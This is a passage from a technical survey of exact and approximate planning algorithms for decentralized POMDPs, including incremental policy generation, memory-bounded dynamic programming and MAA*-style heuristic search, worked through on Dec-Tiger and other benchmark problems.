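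A belief can also be unrealistic about the partner. In Dec-Tiger, pruning keeps "open the left door" as a last action even if the tiger is equally likely to be behind either door, because opening the left door is the best reply to a partner who is certain to open it. The partner's action is kept for the same reason, so neither agent's bad choice can be pruned while the other's remains.

Bernstein and colleagues informally suggested removing a tree from each agent at the same time, but did not develop an algorithm for doing so. In the two-action game from the first section, the ordinary test cannot remove A from either agent, because A is the best reply to A. A test on pairs could remove both A's, since B does better against B and both agents gain if they switch together.

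The growth in Dec-Tiger can be calculated by hand. The sound an agent hears after opening a door carries no information. A two-step tree that opens a door and then chooses a different action for each sound is therefore worth exactly the average of two trees that ignore the sound, so a mixture of those two dominates it. This leaves three trees that begin by opening the left door, three that begin by opening the right door and nine that begin by listening, or 15 out of 27. At horizon 3, the same argument leaves 15 + 15 + 15² = 255, which is how many nodes policy iteration kept after three backups. At horizon 4 it would leave 65,535. Removing dominated trees reduces the total, but the number that remain still roughly squares with every step.

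Corona and Charpillet (2012), in *Distribution over Beliefs for Memory Bounded Dec-POMDP Planning*, observe that exact removal generally leaves about the same order of magnitude of trees as the backup created. Many later planners therefore keep only a fixed number of trees at each step and give up the guarantee of an optimal solution. Other methods reduce the work and keep that guarantee.

### Incremental policy generation

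Amato and colleagues use the fact that an agent's own action and observation can rule out some states. A robot that sees a wall on its right may not know where it is, but it must be somewhere with a wall on the right. Subtrees useful only elsewhere need not be considered after that observation.

Their method, incremental policy generation, replaces the exhaustive backup. It does the following for each action that an agent could take first.

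1. For each observation that could follow, it finds the states that are possible afterwards, allowing for any earlier state and any actions by the partners.
2. It applies the dominance test to the existing trees, using only those states, and keeps a separate list of useful subtrees for that observation.
3. It builds every tree that begins with the action and takes each subtree from the list for its observation.

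The ordinary dominance test then removes further trees. In the paper's illustration, an agent has three old trees and an action that can lead to two observations. All three trees are useful after the first observation, but only one is useful after the second. The method therefore builds 3 × 1 = 3 trees for that action, while an exhaustive backup would build 3 × 3 = 9.

The result is still optimal because, if a subtree is missing from the list for an observation, some mixture of the listed subtrees does at least as well in every state that could follow. Any longer tree that used the missing subtree after that observation would therefore be dominated.

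If the planner knows where the team starts, the method can rule out more states by considering only those that the agent could reach from there with a given history. The number of histories grows exponentially, so Amato and colleagues used this information only for the half of the steps nearest the start. The table gives the longest horizon that each version solved within two hours and 2 gigabytes of memory.

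| Problem | States | Observations per agent | Original algorithm | Incremental generation | With a known start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meeting on a 3-by-3 grid | 81 | 9 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Box pushing | 100 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Mars rovers | 256 | 8 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

In box pushing, eight trees per agent remain at horizon 2, so an exhaustive backup to horizon 3 would build 4 · 8⁵ = 131,072 trees per agent. Incremental generation built 320 trees for one agent and 256 for the other, and took 1,159 seconds. With a known start state, it built six trees for each agent and took six seconds.

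The rover problem remains difficult because the number of trees a backup can produce grows exponentially with the number of observations. With six actions and eight observations, a backup can produce 1,536 new trees from two old ones and 39,366 from three. A forward search that merges equivalent histories reached horizon 4 on this problem, but only horizon 3 on the other two.

The method depends on observations that rule out states. In Dec-Tiger, an agent that listens can never rule out either position of the tiger, because any sound might be wrong. After opening a door, it knows that the two positions are equally likely, so the planner can ignore subtrees that are useful only when one position is more likely.

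In *Point-based Dynamic Programming for DEC-POMDPs*, Szer and Charpillet (2006) had earlier worked out which multiagent beliefs are relevant and used them to avoid the linear programmes. Their method has an optimal and an approximate version. Amato and colleagues note that taking the partners' histories into account in this way is doubly exponential in the worst case.

### Lossless compression of the partner's policies

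The dominance test also becomes slow because a multiagent belief needs an entry for every partner tree in every state. In *Exact Dynamic Programming for Decentralized POMDPs with Lossless Policy Compression*, Boularias and Chaib-Draa (2008) shorten these beliefs by describing the partner's trees through sequences of actions and observations. They keep only linearly independent sequences, meaning those the planner cannot work out from the others.

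No information is lost, because the team's value depends on the partner's policy only through the probability that it follows each sequence. With two actions and two observations, there are eight two-step sequences, such as "send, hear a collision, wait". Two of the eight probabilities are redundant, because for each first action, the probabilities of the next actions must add up to the same total after either observation. Six numbers are enough to describe any two-step policy or mixture of policies. For three steps, 22 numbers are enough, although there are 128 policy trees, and for four steps, 86 are enough, although there are 32,768.

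In the broadcast problem, a belief over five states and the 300 trees kept at horizon 4 has 1,500 entries. Compression would reduce this to at most 430, so the dominance tests would take less computation, but no additional trees would be dominated.

Boularias and Chaib-draa's *Planning in Decentralized POMDPs with Predictive Policy Representations* develops the same kind of description as an alternative to both trees and finite-state controllers.

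### An integer programme over sequences

Sequences can also replace trees altogether. *Mixed Integer Linear Programming For Exact Finite-Horizon Planning In Decentralized Pomdps* (Aras, Dutech and Charpillet, 2018; first appeared in 2007) treats a policy as a set of sequences and uses a standard optimiser to choose the set. In Dec-Tiger at horizon 4, an agent has about 14 million trees but only 777 sequences, 648 of which run for all four steps.

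The variable x(p) is 1 if the agent's policy contains sequence p and 0 if it does not. Two kinds of constraint make sure that the chosen sequences form a proper policy:

- The policy contains exactly one first action, so Σ x(a) = 1.
- After a sequence p in the policy and any observation o, the agent takes exactly one next action, so x(p) = Σ x(poa), where the sum runs over the actions a.

For two agents, the value of a joint policy is

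Σ ν(p, r) · x₁(p) · x₂(r),

where p and r are full-length sequences of agents 1 and 2. The number ν(p, r) is the probability of the observations in the two sequences, given their actions, multiplied by the total expected reward along them. The planner can compute it in advance.

The product x₁(p) · x₂(r) is not linear, so Aras and colleagues replace it with a new variable y(p, r) between 0 and 1. They link this variable to the policies with

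Σ y(p, r) = |O₂|^(h−1) · x₁(p) for each p,

where the sum runs over r, and add a matching constraint for agent 2. In Dec-Tiger at horizon 4, agent 2 can receive 2³ = 8 different series of observations before its last action, so its policy contains eight full-length sequences. If agent 1's policy contains p, then p must pair with all eight of them. Otherwise it pairs with none. These constraints force y(p, r) to be 1 when both policies contain their sequences and 0 in every other case. The programme has 648² = 419,904 of these variables, compared with about 206 trillion pairs of trees.

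Aras and colleagues also remove dominated sequences before solving the programme. A full-length sequence is dominated if replacing its last action with some mixture of other actions does at least as well against every sequence of the partner. A shorter sequence is dominated if all its continuations are. In the broadcast problem at horizon 5, this removed about 75 per cent of each agent's sequences. That leaves each agent about 128 of its 512 full-length sequences, which form about 16,000 pairs instead of 262,144.

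Pruning removed no policies in Dec-Tiger. If the two agents have heard the tiger on opposite sides, it is equally likely to be on either side, and each last action is the best reply to the same action by the partner, so no action is dominated.

Bounds on the optimal value can shorten the search further. The value the team would get by pooling its observations is an upper bound. The planner can get a lower bound by adding one safe step to the best shorter plan. In Dec-Tiger at horizon 4, the team can follow the optimal three-step plan and listen once more, which gives a lower bound of 5.19 − 2 = 3.19.

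The table gives running times in seconds. The last column shows the fastest combination of sequence removal and bounds. Aras and colleagues took the times for the two older methods from earlier publications, so the times in the table come from different computers.

| Problem | Horizon | Original algorithm | Point-based version | Integer programme | With refinements |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcast | 3 | 5 | 1 | 0.86 | 0.84 |
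| Broadcast | 4 | about 1,000 | 2 | 900 | 10.2 |
| Broadcast | 5 | – | about 100,000 | Out of memory | 25 |
| Dec-Tiger | 3 | – | several seconds | 3.7 | 3.5 |
| Dec-Tiger | 4 | – | several hours | over 1,800 | 72 |

Different refinements helped on the two problems. The broadcast result at horizon 5 used sequence removal and the upper bound, while the Dec-Tiger result at horizon 4 used only the lower bound. Adding sequence removal to the latter increased the time to 175 seconds, because the planner searched for dominated sequences and found none.

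*An Investigation into Mathematical Programming for Finite Horizon Decentralized POMDPs* (Aras and Dutech, 2014) develops two further programmes based on game theory and extends the removal of needless histories. These programmes outperform dynamic programming. They are usually slower than forward search, but on some problems they are ten to a hundred times faster. The number of sequences still grows exponentially with the horizon, and solving an integer programme can take time exponential in its size, so the worst case remains doubly exponential.

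## Keeping only a fixed number of policies at each step

Exact dynamic programming runs out of memory because it keeps every policy tree that is useful under some belief, however unlikely the belief. *Point-based Dynamic Programming for DEC-POMDPs* concentrated on beliefs the team can reach, but did not limit the number of trees. Memory-bounded dynamic programming (MBDP), which Seuken and Zilberstein introduced in 2007, keeps at most W trees per agent after each backup, choosing those that do well in situations the team is likely to face.

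### Likely beliefs and the best trees for them

The planner needs a horizon h, a tree limit W and a few simple policies for the whole team. For two agents, it works as follows.

1. Give each agent one single-action tree per action.
2. Build every tree that is one step longer, using the kept trees as subtrees (an exhaustive backup).
3. Choose one of the simple policies and compute the probability of each state if the team had followed it up to the step where the new trees begin.
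4. Evaluate every pair of new trees under these probabilities. Move the best pair to the agents' lists of kept trees.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until each list has W trees, then discard all the others.
6. Go back to step 2. When the trees are h steps long, return the pair with the highest value from the starting distribution b₀.

The planner runs the simple policies forwards from the start and builds the trees backwards from the end. One such policy acts as if the team saw the true state after every step, and another acts at random. In a recursive version, the planner solves the whole problem once and then uses that solution to generate better beliefs for a second attempt. Only the planner uses these beliefs, to compare trees.

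In Dec-Tiger with one step left, if the belief is 0.97 that the tiger is on the left, the selected policy is "open right" for both agents, worth 0.97 × 20 − 0.03 × 50 = 17.9. If the belief is 50:50, the selected policy is for both to listen, worth −2.

### Why time and memory grow linearly

Each backup starts from at most W trees per agent, so its size does not depend on the horizon. In Dec-Tiger with W = 7, each agent gets 3 · 7² = 147 new trees, which form 21,609 pairs. The total work therefore grows linearly with the horizon.

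Memory also grows linearly, because each new tree is a root with pointers to trees the planner has already stored. A 100-step plan therefore needs at most 700 nodes per agent, whereas a full tree would have about 10³⁰.

*Improved Memory-Bounded Dynamic Programming for Decentralized POMDPs* (Seuken and Zilberstein, 2012; first published in 2007) reports that MBDP reached horizon 100,000 on the broadcast problem within 24 hours. No earlier algorithm had gone beyond horizon 10 on the standard test problems. The point-based algorithm stopped at horizon 8 on the broadcast problem, with a value of 7.40 against MBDP's 7.49.

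The broadcast problem is an easy test, however. From horizon 3 onwards, MBDP's published values exactly match those of a fixed schedule in which agent 2 sends only at step 2 and agent 1 sends at every other step. This schedule earns 2.99 over the first three steps and 0.9 at each later one, or 90.29 at horizon 100. At long horizons these values are slightly below the optimum, although Seuken and Zilberstein thought they were probably optimal at every horizon. Having agent 2 also send at steps 34, 66 and 99 raises the value at horizon 100 to 90.76, because agent 2 almost certainly has a message by then and agent 1 gets an extra chance to receive one. MBDP's loss is only half a per cent, but its output gives no indication of it.

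### Observations become the bottleneck

With |A| actions and |O| observations, a backup builds |A| · W^|O| trees per agent, and the planner evaluates every pair. The number of trees no longer depends on the horizon, but it still grows exponentially with the number of observations.

| Problem | Actions | Observations | Tree limit | Trees per agent | Pairs per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dec-Tiger | 3 | 2 | 3 | 27 | 729 |
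| Dec-Tiger | 3 | 2 | 20 | 1,200 | 1.44 million |
| Seuken and Zilberstein's example | 2 | 5 | 5 | 6,250 | 39 million |
| Box pushing | 4 | 5 | 3 | 972 | 944,784 |
| Box pushing | 4 | 5 | 7 | 67,228 | 4.5 billion |
| Mars rovers | 6 | 8 | 3 | 39,366 | 1.5 billion |

The planner must also evaluate each pair in every state, and box pushing has 100 states. A user could lower W, but a small W leaves few subtrees to choose from in the next backup.

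### Partial backups

Seuken and Zilberstein's improved algorithm considers only the most likely observations. A robot that has just turned away from a door is unlikely to see that door at the next step. The algorithm takes a likely belief and the joint action that a simple policy would choose there, ranks the joint observations by probability, and picks the k most likely observations for each agent. It builds trees with branches for these observations only, then fills in each missing branch by local search, choosing the kept subtree with the highest expected value.

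The number of new trees falls to |A| · Wᵏ. For box pushing with W = 3 and k = 3, that is 108 trees per agent and 11,664 pairs, about 1 per cent of the full number. If W, k and the number of agents are fixed, time and memory are polynomial in the size of the problem.

Seuken and Zilberstein introduced box pushing as a test problem for this algorithm. They reported values of 189 at horizon 10 and 2,112 at horizon 100, but called them preliminary and asked readers not to use them for comparison.

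They also bound the loss due to the partial backups. Let p be the smallest probability, over all histories and joint actions, that the next observations are among those considered. The loss is at most

h² · (1 − p) · (Rmax − Rmin).

This bound is weak at long horizons. Any two policies differ in value by at most h · (Rmax − Rmin), so the bound improves on this limit only if 1 − p is below 1/h. At horizon 100, the ignored observations would need a combined probability below 1 per cent in every situation. Seuken and Zilberstein describe the bound as mainly of theoretical interest.

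### Merging observations by value

A rare observation can matter a great deal, and two common ones may call for the same response. *Value-Based Observation Compression for DEC-POMDPs* (Carlin and Zilberstein, 2008) therefore merges observations according to how much value the team would lose by merging them. Merged observations must lead to the same subtree.

Suppose an agent can receive three observations, with probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. The same subtree is best after the first two, but using it after the third would reduce the value by 50. Merging the first two therefore loses no value, while merging the third with either would reduce the expected value by 0.1 × 50 = 5. The planner merges the first two and still tries every subtree after the third. A partial backup with k = 2 would instead keep the two common observations and fill in a single subtree for the rare one.

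The loss also depends on the partner, so for each observation the planner finds the loss under the partner's worst action and subtree. It sums these losses over a group of observations, finds the shared subtree with the smallest total, and merges the two groups whose merger gives the smallest loss. It repeats this until k groups remain.

Carlin and Zilberstein tested the method on a harder version of box pushing, in which the robots restart in a random position after each delivery. Both algorithms kept three trees per agent.

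| Method | Horizon 5 | Horizon 10 | Horizon 20 | Horizon 50 | Horizon 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial backups, k = 2 | 51.6 | 71.3 | 55.2 | 47.8 | 38.2 |
| Merging, k = 2 | 69.1 | 88.6 | 127.2 | 221.7 | 350.4 |
| Partial backups, k = 3 | 79.1 | 90.9 | 96.0 | 80.8 | 72.8 |
| Merging, k = 3 | 72.3 | 103.9 | 149.8 | 278.7 | 503.8 |

The values for partial backups fall as the horizon grows, which shows how badly a bounded search can go wrong. With k = 2, the 100-step plan is worth 38.2. The team could have got 53.3 by following the 10-step plan, worth 71.3, and then standing still for 90 steps, losing 0.2 at each step.

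Merging added little to the running time. With k = 3 it took 470 seconds per step, compared with 459 for partial backups, so either method needs about 13 hours for horizon 100. Carlin and Zilberstein also tested a three-by-three meeting problem with six observations, chosen because it should favour partial backups. Merging still scored higher at horizon 100, with 13.0 compared with 11.6.

### Finding the best trees without listing them all

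Both remedies still list candidates and then discard nearly all of them. Point-based incremental pruning (PBIP), which Dibangoye, Mouaddib and Chaib-draa introduced in 2009, replaces the list with a branch-and-bound search. As Corona and Charpillet describe it, the search for each belief first fixes a joint action and then chooses a pair of subtrees for one joint observation at a time. Each agent's subtree must depend only on its own observation, but the planner computes an upper bound by ignoring this requirement for the observations it has not yet handled.

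In Dec-Tiger with two steps left and the tiger equally likely to be behind either door, the upper bound for both agents listening first is 10.8, because a team that could share what it heard would open the door opposite the growl whenever both agents heard it on the same side. If both open the left door first, the bound is −15 − 2 = −17. The other joint actions have bounds of −17, −48 or −102. Once the search has found the plan of listening twice, worth −4, it can skip every pair of policies that does not begin with both agents listening. That removes 648 of the 729 pairs without evaluating any of them.

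The worst case remains exponential in the number of observations. In box pushing at horizon 20 with W = 7, the original depth-first search took 11,336 seconds, but following the most promising option first reduced this to 67 seconds. Amato and colleagues also sped up PBIP by combining it with incremental policy generation.

In 2010, Wu, Zilberstein and Chen introduced point-based policy generation, which constructs a joint policy for each belief directly. For a given joint action, each agent needs a rule that assigns one of the W kept subtrees to each observation. With 20 trees and five observations, an agent has 20⁵ = 3.2 million such rules. But if the partner's rule is fixed, the planner can choose the best subtree for each observation separately, which takes 5 × 20 = 100 comparisons. The practical version improves the agents' rules in turn, so it can keep many more trees. Because it alternates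 between agents, it may stop at a local optimum, even for a single step.

Adding agents creates a separate problem, because the planner has to compare combinations of trees. If five agents have 27 trees each, there are about 14 million combinations. Wu and colleagues' *Rollout Sampling Policy Iteration for Decentralized POMDPs* (2010) presents an algorithm that uses bounded memory and runs in time that grows linearly with the number of agents.

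### What the discarded trees cost

Exact dynamic programming discards a tree only if the others can replace it in every situation, whereas MBDP also discards trees that are just not the best for the sampled beliefs. If W = 2 in Dec-Tiger and the two sampled beliefs are those in the example above, the planner keeps "open right" and "listen" as last actions and discards "open left", which no later backup can restore. The optimal three-step plan is worth 5.19, but its value falls to −0.24 if the agents have to listen whenever they would have opened the left door.

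A larger limit helps, but it takes much more computation. Corona and Charpillet compared several methods on Dec-Tiger at horizon 100, averaging over 50 runs. Their own method, PSMBDP, is in the last row.

| Method | Tree limit | Value | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| MBDP | 7 | 91.59 | 5.92 |
| PBIP | 7 | 88.33 | 0.27 |
| MBDP | 20 | 138.37 | 540.62 |
| PBIP | 20 | 139.68 | 14.84 |
| PSMBDP | 7 | 166.27 | 1.67 |

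A team that repeated the optimal three-step plan 33 times and then listened once would earn about 169.3, more than any of these. That plan never needs more than three different trees per agent at any step, so a limit of seven is large enough, and MBDP's loss here comes from choosing the wrong trees.

MBDP chooses each pair of trees for a single belief, regardless of what the trees already kept can achieve. PSMBDP samples more beliefs than it keeps trees, in this case 100 beliefs for at most seven trees, and looks for the set of trees with the highest average value over all of them. It starts with the best pair for the average belief. It then adds one tree for one agent at a time, choosing the tree that raises this average most, and stops early if no addition helps. In Dec-Tiger it usually kept only five trees, which also saved time.

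In a firefighting problem with two agents and four houses, the gain was large: at horizon 50 with W = 7, PSMBDP scored −97.43 and PBIP −183.06. In box pushing at horizon 20, the gain was small, with PSMBDP scoring 441 against 421 for the faster version of PBIP. PSMBDP's results still depend heavily on the choice of beliefs. When Corona and Charpillet sampled them differently, its value in Dec-Tiger fell to 91.20, no better than MBDP's.

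Sampling more beliefs does not guarantee a bound on the error either. For a single agent, a planner can bound the error by sampling beliefs densely enough, because similar beliefs have similar values. Seuken and Zilberstein explain that this fails for teams because the best tree also depends on the partner's policy, which a planner working backwards has not yet chosen.

Partial guarantees exist. Carlin and Zilberstein's planner can compute a bound on the value lost in each merger at the chosen belief, and could stop merging when the loss became too high. But this bound is relative to a full backup of the same W trees, not to the optimum. They also describe an earlier method by Amato and others that keeps a tree only if it beats the rest by more than ε under some belief. If the planner prunes m times per step over a horizon of h steps, the total loss is at most mεh. With ε = 0.1, two rounds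 of pruning per step and a horizon of 50, the bound is 10. This bound covers the discarded trees, but the method has no fixed memory limit and still needs the exhaustive backup.

### The planner's memory and the agents' memory

Keeping at most W trees resembles limiting an agent-state policy to k memory states. An agent following an MBDP plan has to remember only which of at most W trees it is in at each step, so it could carry out the plan with W memory states and a clock.

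However, the two limits have different purposes. With a limit on the agents' memory, the planner looks for the best policy that such agents can carry out, and planning for longer cannot produce a policy outside that class. MBDP's limit is there only to keep planning tractable. The agents may remember their whole histories, and a planner with more memory can raise W. If W is large enough to keep every tree and the planner uses full backups, the result is optimal.

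## Heuristic search with upper bounds: MAA* and its successors

Unlike the backward methods of the last two sections, a planner that works forwards from a known start need not keep trees for situations the team may never face, or guess which situations matter. MAA\* (Szer, Charpillet and Zilberstein, 2005) was the first heuristic search of this kind that always finds an optimal joint policy if it finishes.

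Their algorithm, multi-agent A* (MAA*), adapts A*, a standard method for finding shortest routes. A* extends the most promising partial route first, judging each one by its length so far plus an optimistic estimate of the distance left. In MAA*, a partial solution is a joint policy φ for the first t steps, and its score is

F(φ) = V(φ) + H(φ),

where V(φ) is the exact expected reward over those steps and H(φ) is an estimate of the reward over the remaining steps. To expand φ, the planner adds one more step in every possible way, giving each agent an action for every local history it could have by then.

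The estimate must be an admissible heuristic, meaning it is never below the true best value. As in SPIDER, the planner can then discard a partial policy if its score is no higher than the value of a complete policy already found. The best complete policy found is optimal when no remaining partial policy has a higher score.

### Why revealing the state gives an upper bound

Szer and colleagues obtain H by supposing that the team learns the true state after the first t steps. Their proof runs as follows.

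1. Following φ leads to joint history θ with probability P(θ), and the state is then s with probability P(s | θ).
2. After θ, the agents follow some continuation Δ(θ). The expected reward over the remaining steps is Σ P(θ) · P(s | θ) · V(s, Δ(θ)), summed over histories and states.
3. In state s, no continuation can earn more than V*(s), the most that any joint policy could earn starting from s. Replacing V(s, Δ(θ)) with V*(s) can therefore only raise the total.
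4. The histories now matter only through the overall probability of each state, so the bound is Σ P(s | φ) · V*(s).

The bound is optimistic because it allows the best continuation for each state, while the real team must often use the same continuation in several states. Any function h(s) that is at least V*(s) can replace V*(s) in the bound. The planner then needs only one value for each combination of state and remaining steps, instead of one for each joint history.

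Szer and colleagues propose three such functions. The table compares them on Dec-Tiger at horizon 4, for a partial policy in which both agents listen at the first step. The optimal value for this problem is 4.80.

| Heuristic | What the agents see after the first step | Score |
|---|---|---|
| MDP | The state at every step | −2 + 60 = 58 |
| POMDP | The state once, then everyone's observations | −2 + 30.8 = 28.8 |
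| Recursive | The state once, then only their own observations | −2 + 16 = 14 |

With the MDP heuristic, the team opens the correct door three times. With the POMDP and recursive heuristics, it knows the tiger's position only until it opens a door, and then has to listen again. The MDP heuristic takes polynomial time to compute, while the POMDP heuristic requires solving a PSPACE-complete problem. The recursive heuristic runs MAA* on a shorter problem from every possible state.

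### A search in Dec-Tiger

At horizon 3, the MDP heuristic adds 40 to a one-step policy and 20 to a two-step policy. The nine possible first steps have these scores.

| First step | Number of joint actions | Expected reward | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both listen | 1 | −2 | 38 |
| Both open the same door | 2 | −15 | 25 |
| One listens, the other opens a door | 4 | −46 | −6 |
| The agents open different doors | 2 | −100 | −60 |

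The search then proceeds as follows.

1. The planner expands "both listen". Each agent has nine ways to respond to the two possible sounds, so there are 81 two-step policies. The best of them is to listen again, with a score of −4 + 20 = 16.
2. The highest score is now 25, so the planner expands both policies that begin by opening the same door. Their best continuations score only 3.
3. It returns to "listen twice". Each agent now has four possible histories and 81 ways to respond to them, which gives 6,561 complete joint policies. The best is worth 5.19.
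4. The planner discards everything with a score below 5.19, including the six first steps it never expanded. However, 15 other two-step policies still score higher. For example, if each agent opens a door after a single sound, the score is 5.8. The planner has to expand all 15 to prove that 5.19 is optimal.

This makes 9 + 3 × 81 + 16 × 6,561 = 105,228 evaluations, or about 2 per cent of the 4.8 million joint policies. The recursive heuristic would lower the score for opening the same door from 25 to 3, which would avoid two expansions, or 162 evaluations. It does not help with one step left, when both heuristics add 20 because a team that has just seen the tiger needs no further information.

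### The 2005 results and a discrepancy

The table shows how many pairs of partial or complete policies the planner evaluated at horizon 4. The last row comes from a later online copy of the paper, *MAA* (2012).

| Problem | Value | Pairs, MDP heuristic | Time | Pairs, recursive heuristic | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcast channel | 3.89 | 33,556,500 | 3 hours | 16,778,260 | 1.5 hours |
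| Dec-Tiger | −8 | 1,818,264,713 | over a month | 43,053,372 | 2.5 hours |
| Dec-Tiger without the penalty for jointly opening the tiger's door | 40 | 344,426,508 | 25 hours | 344,400,183 | 25 hours |
| Dec-Tiger, 2012 copy | 4.80 | 944,512,102 | – | 879,601,444 | – |

On the broadcast channel, the planner with the MDP heuristic evaluated 3 per cent of the 1.07 billion pairs that a brute-force search would evaluate. It found the optimal policy within a few minutes and spent the remaining hours proving it was optimal.

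The 2005 values for Dec-Tiger, −4, −6 and −8 at horizons 2, 3 and 4, do not match the standard rewards. A team earns these values by always listening, but 5.19 is attainable at horizon 3. Szer and colleagues describe their rewards only in words, so the reason for the mismatch is unclear. The 2012 copy gives 5.19 and 4.80 at horizons 3 and 4, but its results section does not explain the change. Its count at horizon 3 is 105,228, as in the search above, so the later figures do fit the standard rewards.

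The discrepancy matters because the most impressive speed-up, from over a month to 2.5 hours, comes from the earlier figures. In that run, the recursive search evaluated 9 + 81 + 6,561 + 43,046,721 pairs, so it expanded only one policy at each depth before reaching its answer. With the later figures, the recursive heuristic saves only 7 per cent.

### Pruning by bound and pruning by dominance

Dynamic programming prunes by dominance, which leaves an optimal policy for every starting distribution. If the odds of the tiger's starting position changed, it would only have to re-evaluate its final trees. MAA* would have to search again, because it discards policies that look poor from one particular starting distribution.

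MAA* needs much less memory than dynamic programming. In Dec-Tiger at horizon 4, dynamic programming would have to evaluate about 38 billion pairs of trees, even after removing the dominated trees at horizon 3. MAA* evaluated 945 million pairs and never stored more than 19,752 at once, because it can delete a complete policy as soon as it finds a better one. It also avoids the linear programmes that test for dominance. On the broadcast channel, however, it did not always evaluate fewer pairs than dynamic programming.

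The main weakness of MAA* is the number of policies it creates in the last expansion. At horizon 5 in Dec-Tiger, each agent has 16 possible histories before the last step, so expanding a single four-step policy creates 3³² (about 1.9 quadrillion) complete policies, nine times the total number of joint policies for horizon 4. *Scaling Up Optimal Heuristic Search in Dec-POMDPs via Incremental Expansion* (Spaan, Oliehoek and Amato) quotes Seuken and Zilberstein's objection that MAA* can at best solve problems with a horizon one step longer than brute force can.

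### Each step as a Bayesian game

The next improvements came from treating the decision at each step as a separate problem. Once the planner has fixed the policy for the first t steps, it can compute how likely each joint history is. It then has to choose an action for each local history of each agent. This is a Bayesian game, in which each player has private information, called its type, and chooses an action based on it. Here, the type is the agent's local history, and all players receive the same payoff.

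In *Optimal and Approximate Q-value Functions for Decentralized POMDPs*, the score of a decision rule β is

Σ P(θ) · Q(θ, β(θ)),

where Q(θ, a) is the immediate reward for joint action a after history θ plus an upper bound on later rewards. The resulting framework, generalised MAA* (GMAA*), includes several algorithms. If the planner keeps every solution of each game, it is running MAA*. If it keeps only the best one, it finishes in a single pass but may miss the optimum. Keeping the k best solutions is a compromise.

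The same work introduces a tighter heuristic, Q_BG, which assumes that the agents share their observations one step late. It proves that

Q* ≤ Q_BG ≤ Q_POMDP ≤ Q_MDP,

where Q* is the true optimal value. This version of the POMDP heuristic never reveals the state and uses only the pooled observations. The bounds for listening first in Dec-Tiger at horizon 3 show the differences.

| What the agents share | Bound |
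|---|---|
| The state, from the second step onwards (Q_MDP) | 38 |
| All observations, at once (Q_POMDP) | 13.0 |
| All observations, one step late (Q_BG) | 8.8 |
| Nothing (the true value) | 5.19 |

### Merging equivalent histories

In 2009, Oliehoek, Whiteson and Spaan introduced lossless clustering, which lets the planner treat equivalent histories as one. Two local histories are equivalent if they give the agent the same probabilities for every combination of a state and the partners' histories. Each action then has the same expected value after both, so the planner can choose the same action for both. If the agent receives the same observation next, the longer histories are equivalent too, so the planner can build each step's clusters from those of the previous step without listing all the histories.

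In Dec-Tiger, if both agents have only listened, the order of the sounds does not matter, so an agent that heard left and then right is in the same position as one that heard right and then left. Before the fifth step, each agent's 16 possible histories form five clusters, according to how often it heard the tiger on the left. Each agent then has 3⁵ = 243 possible rules for the last step instead of 43 million, and the number of pairs of rules falls from 1.9 quadrillion to 59,049. Clustering made GMAA* the first method to solve Dec-Tiger at horizon 5.

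How much clustering helps depends on the problem. In the broadcast channel problem, all of an agent's histories merge into one, so a fixed schedule is optimal and the planner can handle hundreds of steps. In other problems, few histories are exactly equivalent.

### Creating only the next-best policy

Even with clustering, the search never uses most of the policies that an expansion creates. Spaan and colleagues' algorithm, GMAA*-ICE, therefore creates them one at a time, in order of score. It combines this incremental expansion with incremental clustering.

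1. The planner creates the best extension of a, called b, with a score of 6. It keeps a in the list as a placeholder for its other extensions and lowers its score to 6, since none of them can score higher than b.
2. It breaks the tie in favour of b and creates the best extension of b, called c, with a score of 4. The score of b also falls to 4.
3. The placeholder a now has the highest score, so the planner creates its second-best extension, d, with a score of 5.5.

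A second A* search, nested inside the first, solves each Bayesian game and returns the solutions in the right order. Spaan and colleagues prove that this method expands the same policies as full expansion does, and *Incremental Clustering and Expansion for Faster Optimal Planning in Dec-POMDPs* (2014) gives the same result. The method saves time and memory because the planner does not have to create or store every policy.

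The table gives search times in seconds, with limits of one hour and 2 gigabytes of memory.

| Problem | Horizon | Clustering only | With incremental expansion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dec-Tiger | 5 | 21.03 | 0.02 |
| Dec-Tiger | 6 | Out of memory | 46.43 |
| Firefighting, three houses | 4 | 950.51 | 1.00 |
| Box pushing | 4 | Over an hour | 313.07 |
| Broadcast channel | 900 | 9.57 | 11.11 |

On the broadcast channel, each policy has only four extensions, so incremental expansion adds more work than it saves. A problem can also take less time to solve at a longer horizon. Firefighting took 4.40 seconds at horizon 5 but 0.07 seconds at horizon 6, because the histories happened to cluster better at horizon 6.

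These times exclude computing the heuristic, which took from less than a second to many hours. The heuristic is also difficult to store. It can be stored as a table of values for every joint history, which grows as the search moves forwards in time, or as a set of linear functions of the belief, which grows as the planner works backwards. Spaan and colleagues use the table for early steps and the linear functions for later ones. Even so, computing and storing the heuristic became the bottleneck in several problems.

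### One decision at a time

*Recursive Small-Step Multi-Agent A∗ for Dec-POMDPs* (Koops, Jansen and colleagues, 2023) addressed both bottlenecks. Its algorithm, RS-MAA*, fixes one agent's action after one history, or cluster of histories, at a time. For example, after both agents have listened once in Dec-Tiger, it first chooses what agent 1 should do if that agent heard the tiger on the left. It can drop a bad option from the three available before considering the other three decisions for that step, whereas classical MAA* would create all 81 combinations of the four decisions.

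The search tree becomes much deeper, but each node has only a few branches. *A Semi-Decentralized Approach to Multiagent Control* (Al-Husseini, Kochenderfer and Wray, 2026) compares node counts for Dec-Tiger without clustering. The third step involves eight decisions with three options each, so a search that never backtracks creates 24 nodes, while one classical expansion creates 6,561. At the fourth step, the counts are 48 and 43 million. In practice the search does backtrack, and how often depends on how tight the heuristic is.

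RS-MAA* uses a recursive heuristic in which the agents share all their observations once, after d steps, and then act separately again. Its value is

V(first d steps) + Σ P(τ) · V*(b_τ, h − d),

where τ runs over the possible joint observation histories at that point and b_τ is the resulting belief. V* is the best decentralised value over the remaining steps, given any decisions that the planner has already fixed. For listening first in Dec-Tiger at horizon 3, sharing observations after one step gives a bound of 8.8, compared with 16 when the 2005 recursive heuristic reveals the state.

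Sharing earlier gives a tighter bound, because later observations remain private, but it leaves a longer problem to solve. Koops and colleagues found d = 3 to be a good compromise. They also stop each recursive calculation after 200 nodes and use the highest score still in its list, which is a valid upper bound because no unexplored policy can exceed it. The planner computes these values only when needed and stores them for reuse.

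The table gives times in seconds on Dec-Tiger, with limits of one hour and 16 gigabytes. For GMAA*-ICE, it gives the time for the fastest of three heuristics.

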